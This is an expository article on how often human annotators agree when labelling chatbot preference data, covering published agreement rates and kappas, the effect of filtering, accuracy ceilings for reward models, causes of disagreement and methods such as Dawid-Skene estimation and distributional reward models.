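Two people who compare the same pair of chatbot responses usually pick the same one 60% to 80% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and annotators made mistakes independently, 73% agreement would mean each annotator was right about 84% of the time, so about one label in six would be wrong. Real comparisons do not meet those conditions. The published rates also come from such different procedures that a ten-point gap between two datasets may not reflect any difference between the annotators.

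### Agreement rates since 2020

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked annotators which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. Most comparisons got a single label, but 10–20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, which the researchers used to measure agreement. In doing so, they ignored how confident people were and left out anyone who expressed indifference. Two annotators agreed 72% of the time. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with one another 73% of the time (standard error 4 points).

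The difficulty of the comparison affected agreement more than expertise did. The researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time when a person had written one and a weaker model had produced the other. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. The researchers also kept only annotators who agreed with them often enough during training.

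InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate comes from contractors who had passed a screening test. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also reports that a second group, hired through the same vendors without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The test screened for sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different demographic groups, and there is no obvious reason why that sensitivity should make people agree more about ordinary responses.

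Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports agreement of about 63%, the lowest of the well-known early figures. This figure measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, not among crowdworkers, though later papers cite it as evidence of low agreement among annotators. It is based on about 320 comparisons, so sampling error alone could move it five points either way. The researchers suspected that these comparisons were unusually hard, because their reward model also scored several points lower on them than on the full test set. But the dataset leaves out ties and the weakest preferences, which should have made agreement easier.

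Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time on overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. A single question leaves each person to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety. Agreement was higher on safety than on helpfulness in *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, where student annotators agreed 86% of the time on harmlessness and 70% on helpfulness.

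Two other agreement figures come from unusual scoring rules. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), in its evaluation of the open model Tülu, gives half a point when one of two annotators marks a tie and the other picks a winner. It reports 72% agreement on 119 examples. The same rule would give 78% on the hypothetical tie data in the previous section, where exact matching gave 66%. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, has four labels per comparison and scores each annotator against the others. Agreement averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 task types.

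| Data | Judgement | Labels compared | Ties, if the figure comes with a rule | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Better summary | Two annotators | Left out | 72% |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Better summary | Two researchers | Left out | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Better response | Two screened annotators | – | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Better response | Two unscreened annotators | – | 77.3% |
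| Anthropic, 2022 | More helpful or more harmful | A researcher and a crowdworker | Left out, with the weakest preferences | About 63% |
| Tülu, 2023 | Better response | Two annotators | Half a point if one marks a tie | 72% |
| Safe RLHF, 2023 | Better overall | Crowdworkers | – | 61.7% |
| Safe RLHF, 2023 | More helpful | Crowdworkers | – | 69.0% |
| Safe RLHF, 2023 | Safer | Crowdworkers | – | 66.5% |
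| RMB, 2024 | More helpful | Students | – | 70% |
| RMB, 2024 | More harmless | Students | – | 86% |
| HREF, 2024 | Better response | One person and the other three | – | 67.0% |

The safest comparisons in this table are between rows from the same project, because the prompts, the models that wrote the responses and the treatment of ties all differ across projects.

### Weighted kappas before and after filtering

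More recent datasets tend to report quadratic-weighted kappa. Zhang and colleagues calculated it from the individual labels of two datasets and found low values for both. According to *ResponseRank*, MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in a relevant subject. Annotators could mark a tie or call the winner slightly or significantly better, and weighted kappa was 0.268. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators per comparison rated each response separately for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one rating from the other to get a preference, and weighted kappa was 0.389.

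NVIDIA, which created HelpSteer2, has published much higher figures, and filtering accounts for most of the difference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used direct comparisons that the annotators made alongside their ratings, on the scale from −3 to +3 with no tie option. The raw labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Keeping only the three closest labels per comparison and allowing a spread of at most two points, as for HelpSteer3-Preference, raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping comparisons whose average label rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

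The raw figure of 0.489 is still higher than Zhang and colleagues' 0.389. The difference is plausible because subtracting two ratings combines the errors in both and misses small differences. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

A kappa above 0.8 after this kind of filtering is weak evidence of quality, because the filters can produce one from random labels. Suppose three annotators choose among the six points at random, so the true kappa is zero. About 28% of comparisons would pass the rule on spread, and in nine-tenths of those all three labels would favour the same response. Weighted kappa for the remaining comparisons would be 0.83, and dropping those with an average of zero would raise it to 0.86. (With the points numbered 1 to 6, the figures are 0.76 and 0.77.) NVIDIA's annotators were certainly not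 choosing at random, since the rule on spread removed only 10% of their comparisons and the raw kappa was well above zero.

The rule on spread cannot remove any comparison with five labels, because at least three of the five must favour the same response, and labels on the same side of the scale are never more than two points apart. For example, a comparison labelled +3, +3, +2, −3 and −3 would enter the dataset as +3 with nearly perfect agreement, although two of the five annotators thought the other response was much better.

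Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, ranging from 0.857 for multilingual comparisons to 0.897 for code. They credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as filtering. With more than 6,400 annotators, many of them specialists, recruitment and quality control may well have helped, but we can't tell how much from a kappa calculated after filtering. For the previous dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, they list a kappa of 0.878 beside a count of 9,125 comparisons, but that count includes comparisons whose ratings averaged zero, and the kappa originally reported for that larger set is 0.843. This is the better figure to compare with 0.890, because the HelpSteer3 analysis also includes averages of zero.

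Ratings of single responses show the same pattern. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with others and kept the three closest ratings for each response. It reached 0.791 after they dropped responses with widely spread ratings. By then, NVIDIA and its vendor had excluded about half of the annotations. Kappa for coherence reached only 0.428, perhaps because of the prevalence problem, since the average response scored 3.64 out of 4 and ratings varied little.

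*Llama 2* reports a different statistic, Gwet's AC2 (the weighted version of AC1), which ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. Meta had three people judge each comparison between chatbots on a seven-point scale. These judgements were used to evaluate finished models, not to train the reward model. Agreement was lowest when the two chatbots had similar win rates, as Llama 2 and ChatGPT did, and highest when one was clearly better.

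| Labels | Statistic | Filtering before the calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref: four per comparison, ties allowed | Quadratic-weighted kappa | None | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2: differences between helpfulness ratings | Quadratic-weighted kappa | None | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference: three to five per comparison, no ties | Quadratic-weighted kappa | None | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Closest three labels, wide spreads dropped | 0.843 |
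| HelpSteer2-Preference | Quadratic-weighted kappa | As above, averages of zero dropped | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference: three to five per comparison, no ties | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Closest three labels, wide spreads dropped | 0.890 |
| Llama 2 evaluation: three per comparison, seven-point scale | Gwet's AC2 | None described | 0.37–0.55 |

Only the first three rows use the same statistic on unfiltered labels, and they still differ in their scales and in how they treat ties. None of the values can be converted into a percentage for the table of agreement rates, because weighted kappa depends on how strong the preferences were.

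Annotators can agree closely on preference data when they are asked to classify the text instead of choosing the response they prefer. In *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five researchers named the main human value, such as "information seeking" or "duty and accountability", in each of 200 items from Anthropic's dataset, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85. They had first practised together, discussed the categories at length and agreed how to resolve discrepancies. They were also applying shared definitions, which does not require them to like the same things. The result shows that people can read this material consistently, but it is not a target for agreement on which response is better liked.

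### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose every comparison has one right answer, and each annotator finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

taking the solution in which annotators do better than chance. At 73% agreement, $p$ is 0.84. The majority of three annotators is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

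$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.59 + 0.34 = 0.93$$

So three labels per comparison would reduce the error rate from 16% to 7%.

| Observed agreement | One annotator is right | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75% | 85% |
| 67% | 79% | 89% |
| 73% | 84% | 93% |
| 77% | 87% | 95% |
| 86% | 92% | 98% |

Stiennon and colleagues provide a way to check this. On comparisons with enough shared labels, single annotators agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. If the researchers were as accurate as the annotators, each would be right 83% of the time, and a majority vote of three annotators would be right 92% of the time. The researchers should then agree with that majority 78% of the time, which is close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues found.

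The match would have failed if 44% of the comparisons had an obvious winner and annotators had chosen at random on the rest. Annotators would still have agreed with each other 72% of the time, but taking a majority vote would not have increased agreement with the researchers, because the majority of three random choices is also random. The increase suggests that annotators tended to favor the same response even on many of the comparisons they disagreed about. However, this is only one result, and similar figures in the same study have standard errors of 2 to 4 points.

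When two people have different accuracies, $p$ and $q$, the formula for how often they agree becomes $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. With Anthropic's 63% agreement rate, crowdworkers would be right 75% of the time if the researchers were equally accurate, 69% if the researchers were right 84% of the time, and 63% if the researchers were never wrong. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time and AI annotators did so about 64% of the time. Those figures would likewise be accuracy rates only if the experts made no mistakes.

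### When some comparisons are closer than others

A single accuracy rate treats all comparisons as equally hard. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each comparison has its own probability $\theta$ that an annotator prefers the first response, and $\theta$ replaces $p$ in the formula. Two annotators agree 52% of the time when 60% of people would prefer one response (a reward gap of about 0.4), and 82% of the time when 90% would (a gap of about 2.2).

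There is good evidence that comparisons differ in this way. Anthropic's researchers sorted comparisons by the reward gap their model predicted and checked how often crowdworkers preferred the higher-scoring response. For a model trained only on helpfulness data, the results followed the Bradley-Terry curve closely. Labels split nearly 50:50 when the predicted gap was small and were lopsided when it was large. This doesn't explain why people split, because the curve would look the same whether each person wavered or people had firm but opposite tastes.

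As a result, one agreement rate can describe very different datasets.

| Mix of comparisons | Agreement | Majority of three picks the more popular response | Best possible score against single labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% of people prefer one response on every comparison | 73% | 93% | 84% |
| 90% prefer one response on 70% of comparisons, 60% on the others | 73% | 87% | 81% |
| Everyone agrees on 46% of comparisons, an even split on the others | 73% | Always, where there is one | 73% |

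In the second dataset, a majority vote is right 97% of the time on clear comparisons but only 65% of the time on close ones, so most of the errors that remain after adding labels are in the close comparisons.

### The limit on reward model accuracy

The last column of that table gives the highest accuracy a reward model can be expected to reach. Developers usually measure accuracy by counting how often the model gives the higher score to the response that an annotator chose. If each test comparison has a single label, even a perfect model will miss whenever that annotator sided with the minority. A model does best by always favouring the more popular response, which matches the label with probability $\theta$ or $1-\theta$, whichever is larger.

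The agreement rate gives limits for this ceiling. Let $\delta = |2\theta - 1|$ measure how far people lean towards one response, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. On one comparison, annotators agree with probability $(1+\delta^2)/2$, and the best possible model matches a label with probability $(1+\delta)/2$. Since $\delta$ is never more than 1, $\delta^2$ is never more than $\delta$, so the ceiling is at least the agreement rate. And since the average of $\delta$ cannot exceed the square root of the average of $\delta^2$,

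$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If two annotators agree on 73% of comparisons, the highest accuracy a model can reach in predicting one annotator's labels is between 73% and 84%. It would be 73% if annotators were either unanimous or evenly split on every comparison, and 84% if all comparisons were equally hard.

InstructGPT's reward models agreed 72.4% of the time with the annotators who supplied their training labels, almost exactly the rate at which annotators agreed with each other. A perfect model should usually predict an annotator's labels better than another annotator does, because one person's label is a noisy prediction of another's. If the two figures describe similar comparisons, the models could have been at the highest achievable accuracy or 11 points below it, and only more labels on the same comparisons could show which. The models' accuracy fell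 to 69.6% on annotators whose labels they had not trained on, so part of what they had learned was particular to the people who supplied the data.

Noisy labels also make reward models look more alike than they are. Suppose test labels are right 84% of the time and two models pick the right response 90% and 80% of the time. If the models' mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', the models will score 77% and 70%, so a ten-point difference shrinks to seven. Tested against the majority of three labels, they would score 85% and 76%.

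The choice of test comparisons can change scores by much more than that. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored 92.0% on RewardBench, a popular benchmark that includes pairs such as a correct and an incorrect answer to a maths problem, but 61.57% on the human-labelled English prompts in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Meta's safety reward model averaged 64.5% on the company's own safety test, largely because so many of the comparisons were close. It scored 94.3% where the annotator had called one response significantly better.

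Some researchers avoid the ceiling by testing only on comparisons where people agree. In one check of AI judges, *RMB* used a "golden set" of comparisons on which all three annotators had made the same choice. The judges matched those choices 76% to 98% of the time, depending on the set-up. Testing this way removes most of the noise but also the close comparisons, so a high score shows only that a judge does well on easy ones. The ceiling also applies only to models that are given just the prompt and the responses. A model that was also given the annotator's identity could do better wherever people have different but stable tastes.

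### Shared mistakes and comparisons with no right answer

Calculating accuracy from agreement assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. It cannot detect shared mistakes, since annotators who are right 16% of the time agree as often as annotators who are right 84% of the time. Anthropic's researchers, who did not expect crowdworkers to check many facts, found that the workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, which is likely a shared mistake.

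Suppose one comparison in ten contains a trap like this, which fools 84% of annotators, and that annotators label the others correctly 84% of the time. Agreement is still 73%, but only 77% of the labels are correct. Majority voting makes the labels on the trapped comparisons worse, because the majority of three annotators is wrong 93% of the time. A reward model can learn the same error, and this will not lower its measured accuracy on a test set labelled by the same people.

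The assumption of one right answer is harder to defend for preferences than for facts. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the disagreements they studied to unclear prompts and differences in taste. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) drops the assumption and instead predicts the share of annotators who prefer a response. If three of MultiPref's four annotators choose response A, the usual approach records a win for A and treats the fourth label as an error, whereas the correct prediction under this approach is 75%. Four labels estimate that share only roughly, but rounding it up to 100% would discard information useful to a developer who wants to serve people with different tastes.

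*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tried to find wrong labels directly by training ten reward models on Anthropic's data and averaging the reward gaps they predicted. In about 25% of the training comparisons, the response that the annotator had rejected scored higher on average. GPT-4 agreed with the label on only 16% of the 500 test comparisons where the models' scores most strongly contradicted it, compared with 54% where the scores differed little and 96% where they most strongly supported it. Reversing the most strongly contradicted labels made reward models more accurate on the held-out test.

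If researchers and crowdworkers were equally accurate, Anthropic's 63% agreement would also imply an error rate of a quarter. The match is suggestive, but it doesn't independently confirm that a quarter of the labels are mistakes. Reward models learn the majority's pattern, so their predictions will conflict with labels from people with unusual tastes as readily as with mistaken clicks. GPT-4's judgments may also reflect the majority's tastes. Some of the 25% will be close comparisons, where the models slightly favor one response and either label would be reasonable.

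Stiennon and colleagues had less success cleaning their data. Labels that annotators were less confident about were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than dropping them. Leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers did not help either. One would expect this if the doubtful labels were still right more often than not. A label that is right 60% of the time carries little information, but a reward model trained on thousands of them can still learn what people tend to prefer.

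## Why annotators disagree with one another

Two annotators may disagree because one clicked the wrong button or because they want different things from a chatbot, and a split vote looks the same in the dataset either way. Developers need to know the cause because removing wrong clicks makes the data more accurate, but it becomes less representative of users if they also remove votes that reflect a difference in taste.

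### Five causes

Carelessness is the simplest cause of disagreement. In one comparison from Anthropic's public data, the user asks how to study for a test efficiently, and the annotator chose the response "That's a tough one" over one that gives several tips. The ten reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on this data scored the rejected response 5.86 points higher on average. The annotator most likely made a mistake. Researchers try to catch careless annotators with attention checks, which are questions with an obvious answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports removing 151 of 972 judgements because of failed checks, incomplete response pairs or other abnormal behaviour.

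Unclear instructions make even careful annotators disagree. Suppose one response to a maths problem reaches the right answer through a faulty step, while another reasons well but makes a mistake in the last line. If the guidelines ask only for "the more correct response", annotators have to guess which mistake matters more. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle images, better instructions raised unanimous agreement on whether a response was correct from 61% to 75%. Instructions can also be too precise. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recount how researchers defined television violence so precisely that their annotators agreed closely, but the resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama.

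Sometimes the prompt is underspecified. One user in HelpSteer2 wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to database software. One response was a first-person introduction from a robust and scalable server, while the other showed the database's command line, ready for input. Both readings are sensible, and only the user knows which one was intended.

Annotators may also disagree because two responses are about equally good. When a user in Anthropic's data asked for help with an outdoor running routine, one response was "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other was "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The average reward gap between them across Wang and colleagues' models was 0.003. Even people with identical tastes would probably disagree about which is better.

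Finally, people differ in their tastes and values. In one MultiPref prompt, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. In another, the user asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one response refuses while the other complies. Guidelines could tell annotators which of these to choose, but the labels would record the developer's policy rather than the annotators' preferences.

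Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical way to separate some of these causes. They write the error in a label as a sum:

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of item $j$, $\rho_i$ is a lasting tendency of annotator $i$, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a lapse on one occasion, $t$. In Chew and colleagues' examples, annotators mark claims as true or false. If one person twice accepts that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures and another twice rejects it, they have a lasting difference, perhaps in medical knowledge. Someone who gives two different answers about whether Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is has had a lapse. With one label per person, as in MultiPref, a single comparison isn't enough to distinguish a lasting difference from a lapse. The sum also assumes that each item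 has a true answer, so Chew and colleagues add a version in which each annotator has their own true answer, and a test of which version suits a given task.

### What splits people in practice

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a comparison as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses in 11% of comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

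The researchers then read samples of the diverging comparisons and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because a comparison can fall into several categories.

| Why preferences diverged | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
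| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the chatbot says it is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes, not annotators' mistakes, but the table supports this less firmly than it seems to. Its "Errors" category covers errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. The table has no category for an annotator's slip, so a wrong click on two responses of different lengths would probably count as a disagreement about length. It also has no category for near-equal responses, and the selection rule had already removed comparisons on which nobody felt strongly. The samples were small, at no more than 150 comparisons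 per dataset, and the researchers had to infer the annotators' reasons. Still, in the examples, neither side seems simply wrong.

Standard reward models are poor at recognising comparisons where annotators' preferences diverge. For one model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's averaged ratings, the average gap between the rewards it gave the two responses was 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most saw a tie. Where annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions, the gap was 1.34, much closer to the figure for a clear winner. Zhang and colleagues also paired diverging comparisons with ones where annotators agreed, and tested whether a smaller reward gap identified the diverging one. The standard models were right 40–49% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance. A judge model did no better, naming a winner in 74% of MultiPref's diverging comparisons and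 73% of those where annotators agreed.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that labels split evenly when the predicted gap is small. The definition of "diverging" may explain part of the difference, since it excludes many of the close comparisons that would have a small predicted gap.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Developers also choose whose tastes to record when they hire annotators. *Whose Gold* (Jha, 2026) measured the effect using MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts labelled every comparison. The two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the members of each pool agreed among themselves. The pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the remaining disagreements one pool called a tie. A smaller test on another dataset, MT-Bench, compared the benchmark's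 authors with recruited experts and found that the two groups picked opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 cases.

The 9.2% could arise without any difference in expertise. If all four annotators came from one pool and each independently picked the better response 82% of the time, with no ties, any two would both be right with probability 0.67 and both wrong with probability 0.03. Split into two pairs, they would pick opposite winners in about 9% of the comparisons where each pair agreed internally. Jha does not report such a baseline, but regrouping the four labels into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, would provide one.

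Whatever their cause, the reversals barely affected the overall results, because reversals in opposite directions mostly cancel in an average. The six chatbots compared in MultiPref ranked in the same order whether Jha used the experts' labels or the crowdworkers'. Switching between the two sets of labels changed the chatbots' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points.

Jha warns that longer rankings would be less stable. Two neighbours swap places if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them, and this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Ten chatbots spread evenly over the same range of win rates would be 2.2 points apart, so each neighbouring pair would have about a 19.5% chance of swapping. If the nine pairs are independent, the probability that at least one swaps is

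$$1 - (1 - 0.195)^9 \approx 0.86$$

With twenty chatbots, it is over 0.999. As a check, Jha repeatedly resampled the real comparisons and found that at least one of the six chatbots moved in 28% of the resamples. This matches the formula's answer for six evenly spaced chatbots, but the match looks like a coincidence because the real six are unevenly spaced. Two are only 0.8 points apart, and Jha calculated that this pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping. The formula gives about 60% when applied to all the actual gaps. More crowded rankings are certainly easier to disturb, but 0.86 is a rough estimate based on the shifts of six chatbots.

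Jha also had three open-weight judge models, two from Qwen and one from Google, label 2,500 comparisons with the responses in both orders. On the comparisons where a judge's verdict did not depend on the order, all three agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points. In Jha's planned main analysis, which kept the inconsistent verdicts, the differences were 2.2 to 4.3 points, and two of the three were compatible with zero. The judges may agree more with the crowd because developers trained them mostly on crowdworkers' labels, but this explanation is untested. Response order had a far larger effect than the choice of pool: swapping the responses reversed the judges' verdicts on 24–45% of comparisons.

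### Majority votes and dropped comparisons

The usual way to handle disagreement is a majority vote, which treats a 3–2 split the same as a 5–0 one. Another way is to discard the comparisons annotators disagree on. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked research reports separately, discussed any inconsistencies, and discarded the cases they could not settle. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers several media, removed 15% of its samples because annotators reached no consensus. Dropping contested comparisons makes sense for a benchmark, where each question needs a defensible answer, but it is riskier for training data.

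In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had people in the US and Germany rate single responses to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale, with about three raters per response. They then used DPO to train seven language models to be less toxic, and compared five ways of handling the ratings.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
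|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. However, keeping every rating also gives the model about three times as many examples. The unanimous set must have been very small, because raters differed on about 85% of responses. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both reduce the ratings to one per response. Averaging, which keeps some trace of the dissenting rating, still did clearly better.

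An earlier experiment on summaries also found a drawback to keeping only clear cases. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit data that had several labels each. Annotators had split 11–11 on two summaries of a post about a road trip, and 22–0 on two summaries of a post about dating a married man. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, with high agreement, low agreement, a mixture, or a random selection. The mixture produced the most accurate model and low agreement by far the least accurate. The mixed model's scores also matched experts' ratings of coherence best. However, the high-agreement model was much better than the mixed one at judging whether a summary was faithful to its source.

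The random selection had nearly the same spread of agreement as the mixture. The test comparisons were also random, which favours models trained on similar data. So the experiment is evidence against training only on easy comparisons, but it doesn't show that a deliberate mixture beats a random selection.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they divided Anthropic's data into ten groups by predicted reward gap and trained a model on each. Models trained on the groups with gaps near zero learned almost nothing, and the group with the largest gaps did not produce the best model. But *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports large gains from clear, verified preferences. These findings are compatible if the gains come from correcting wrong labels rather than from removing every comparison on which people disagree.

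### Estimating each annotator's error rates

A vote should give more weight to accurate annotators, but nobody can measure their accuracy without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) estimate the annotators' accuracy and the right answers together. Each annotator $j$ has a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, in which $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the chance that they give label $k$ when the true answer is $t$. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to preference labels, with A, B and tie as the possible answers. The procedure, called expectation maximization, goes as follows.

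1. Guess the probability $\gamma_{it}$ that the true answer to comparison $i$ is $t$. The share of votes for each answer is a reasonable start.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and work out how often each annotator gives each label. Here $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s label on comparison $i$, and the sums cover the comparisons that this annotator labelled:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}$$

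3. Set $\pi_t$, the overall frequency of answer $t$, to the average of $\gamma_{it}$.
4. Use these figures to update the guesses, multiplying over everyone who labelled the comparison:

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',y_{ij}}}$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose ties are impossible and A and B are equally likely to be correct before we see any labels. An annotator who is right 90% of the time chooses A, and two who are right 60% of the time choose B. The probability of these labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is correct and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is. The estimated probability that A is correct is therefore 80%, although the majority chose B. In the next round, this comparison will slightly raise the first annotator's estimated accuracy and lower the others'.

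Huang and colleagues replaced the majority vote with these estimates and dropped the comparisons whose most likely answer was a tie. They also gave less weight in training to comparisons where reliable annotators disagreed. The table shows win rates for Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO on MultiPref, against older versions of GPT-4 on two benchmarks. A judge model chose the winners.

| How the labels were handled | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
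|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, least confident labels dropped | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Equal votes, less weight on disagreements | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated answers | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Estimated answers, less weight on disagreements | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the benefit came from the estimated answers. Across two datasets, two language models, three training methods and three measures, the full method improved 32 of 36 results, 15 of them significantly, and made four worse. Ten of the 15 significant gains involved SimPO, a method related to DPO that was unstable in these experiments. On HelpSteer2, ordinary SimPO cut Llama's AlpacaEval win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and the full method raised it only to 25.6%.

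It is unclear how much of this comes from knowing which annotators are reliable. The estimates raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so the method also works as a filter. For HelpSteer2, the researchers had no annotator identities and used each label's position in the list instead. "Annotator 3" was whoever came third and may not be the same person in every comparison.

The larger problem is the assumption that each comparison has one true answer. Huang and colleagues describe this assumption as a statistical device, but an annotator with consistent minority preferences still gets a low reliability score, just as a careless one does. An annotator who happens to get many close comparisons will also match the estimated answers less often, and the formulas don't account for difficulty. A later model, GLAD, adds a difficulty term for each item.

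### Predicting a distribution

Developers can train on the share of annotators who preferred each response instead of on a single winner. But *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model can express that share only as the difference between the two responses' rewards. An even split produces a difference of zero whether everyone finds the responses equally good or half the annotators strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

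A richer model gives each response a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ that represents how much people differ about it. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution,

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

Choices alone cannot determine the scale of the means and standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that two extra yes-or-no judgements about each response are enough. Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1, and 84% of people would call a response acceptable while 50% would call it good. Its mean must be 1, because half of people place it above that point. Its standard deviation must also be 1, because 84% of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below the mean, and here that point is the "acceptable" threshold of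 0. The method beat the alternatives on four datasets, but the researchers took the extra judgements from reward models and judge models, so the estimated spread depends partly on model outputs.

Zhang and colleagues trained a similar model and fixed the scale by assigning "tie", "slightly better" and "significantly better" to set ranges of the reward gap. On MultiPref, this model and a standard one both predicted individual labels with 66% accuracy, but it picked out the diverging comparison 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard model. It can help a developer decide which comparisons to examine, but it is too unreliable for removing them automatically.

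*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses several reward models and predicts how annotators will split from the share of models that prefer each response. These models need not correspond to real groups of annotators. Suppose annotators split evenly between responses A and B, and again between C and D. The people who prefer A may be the same people who prefer C, or the same people who prefer D. The totals are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires records of each annotator's choices.

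### Whether disagreement is information

A majority vote can mark one of two good answers as wrong, which is the argument for preserving disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, while Malaysia was formed in 1963 with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. They had 20 Malaysians judge whether responses to locally relevant prompts were acceptable, with three people judging three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one response.

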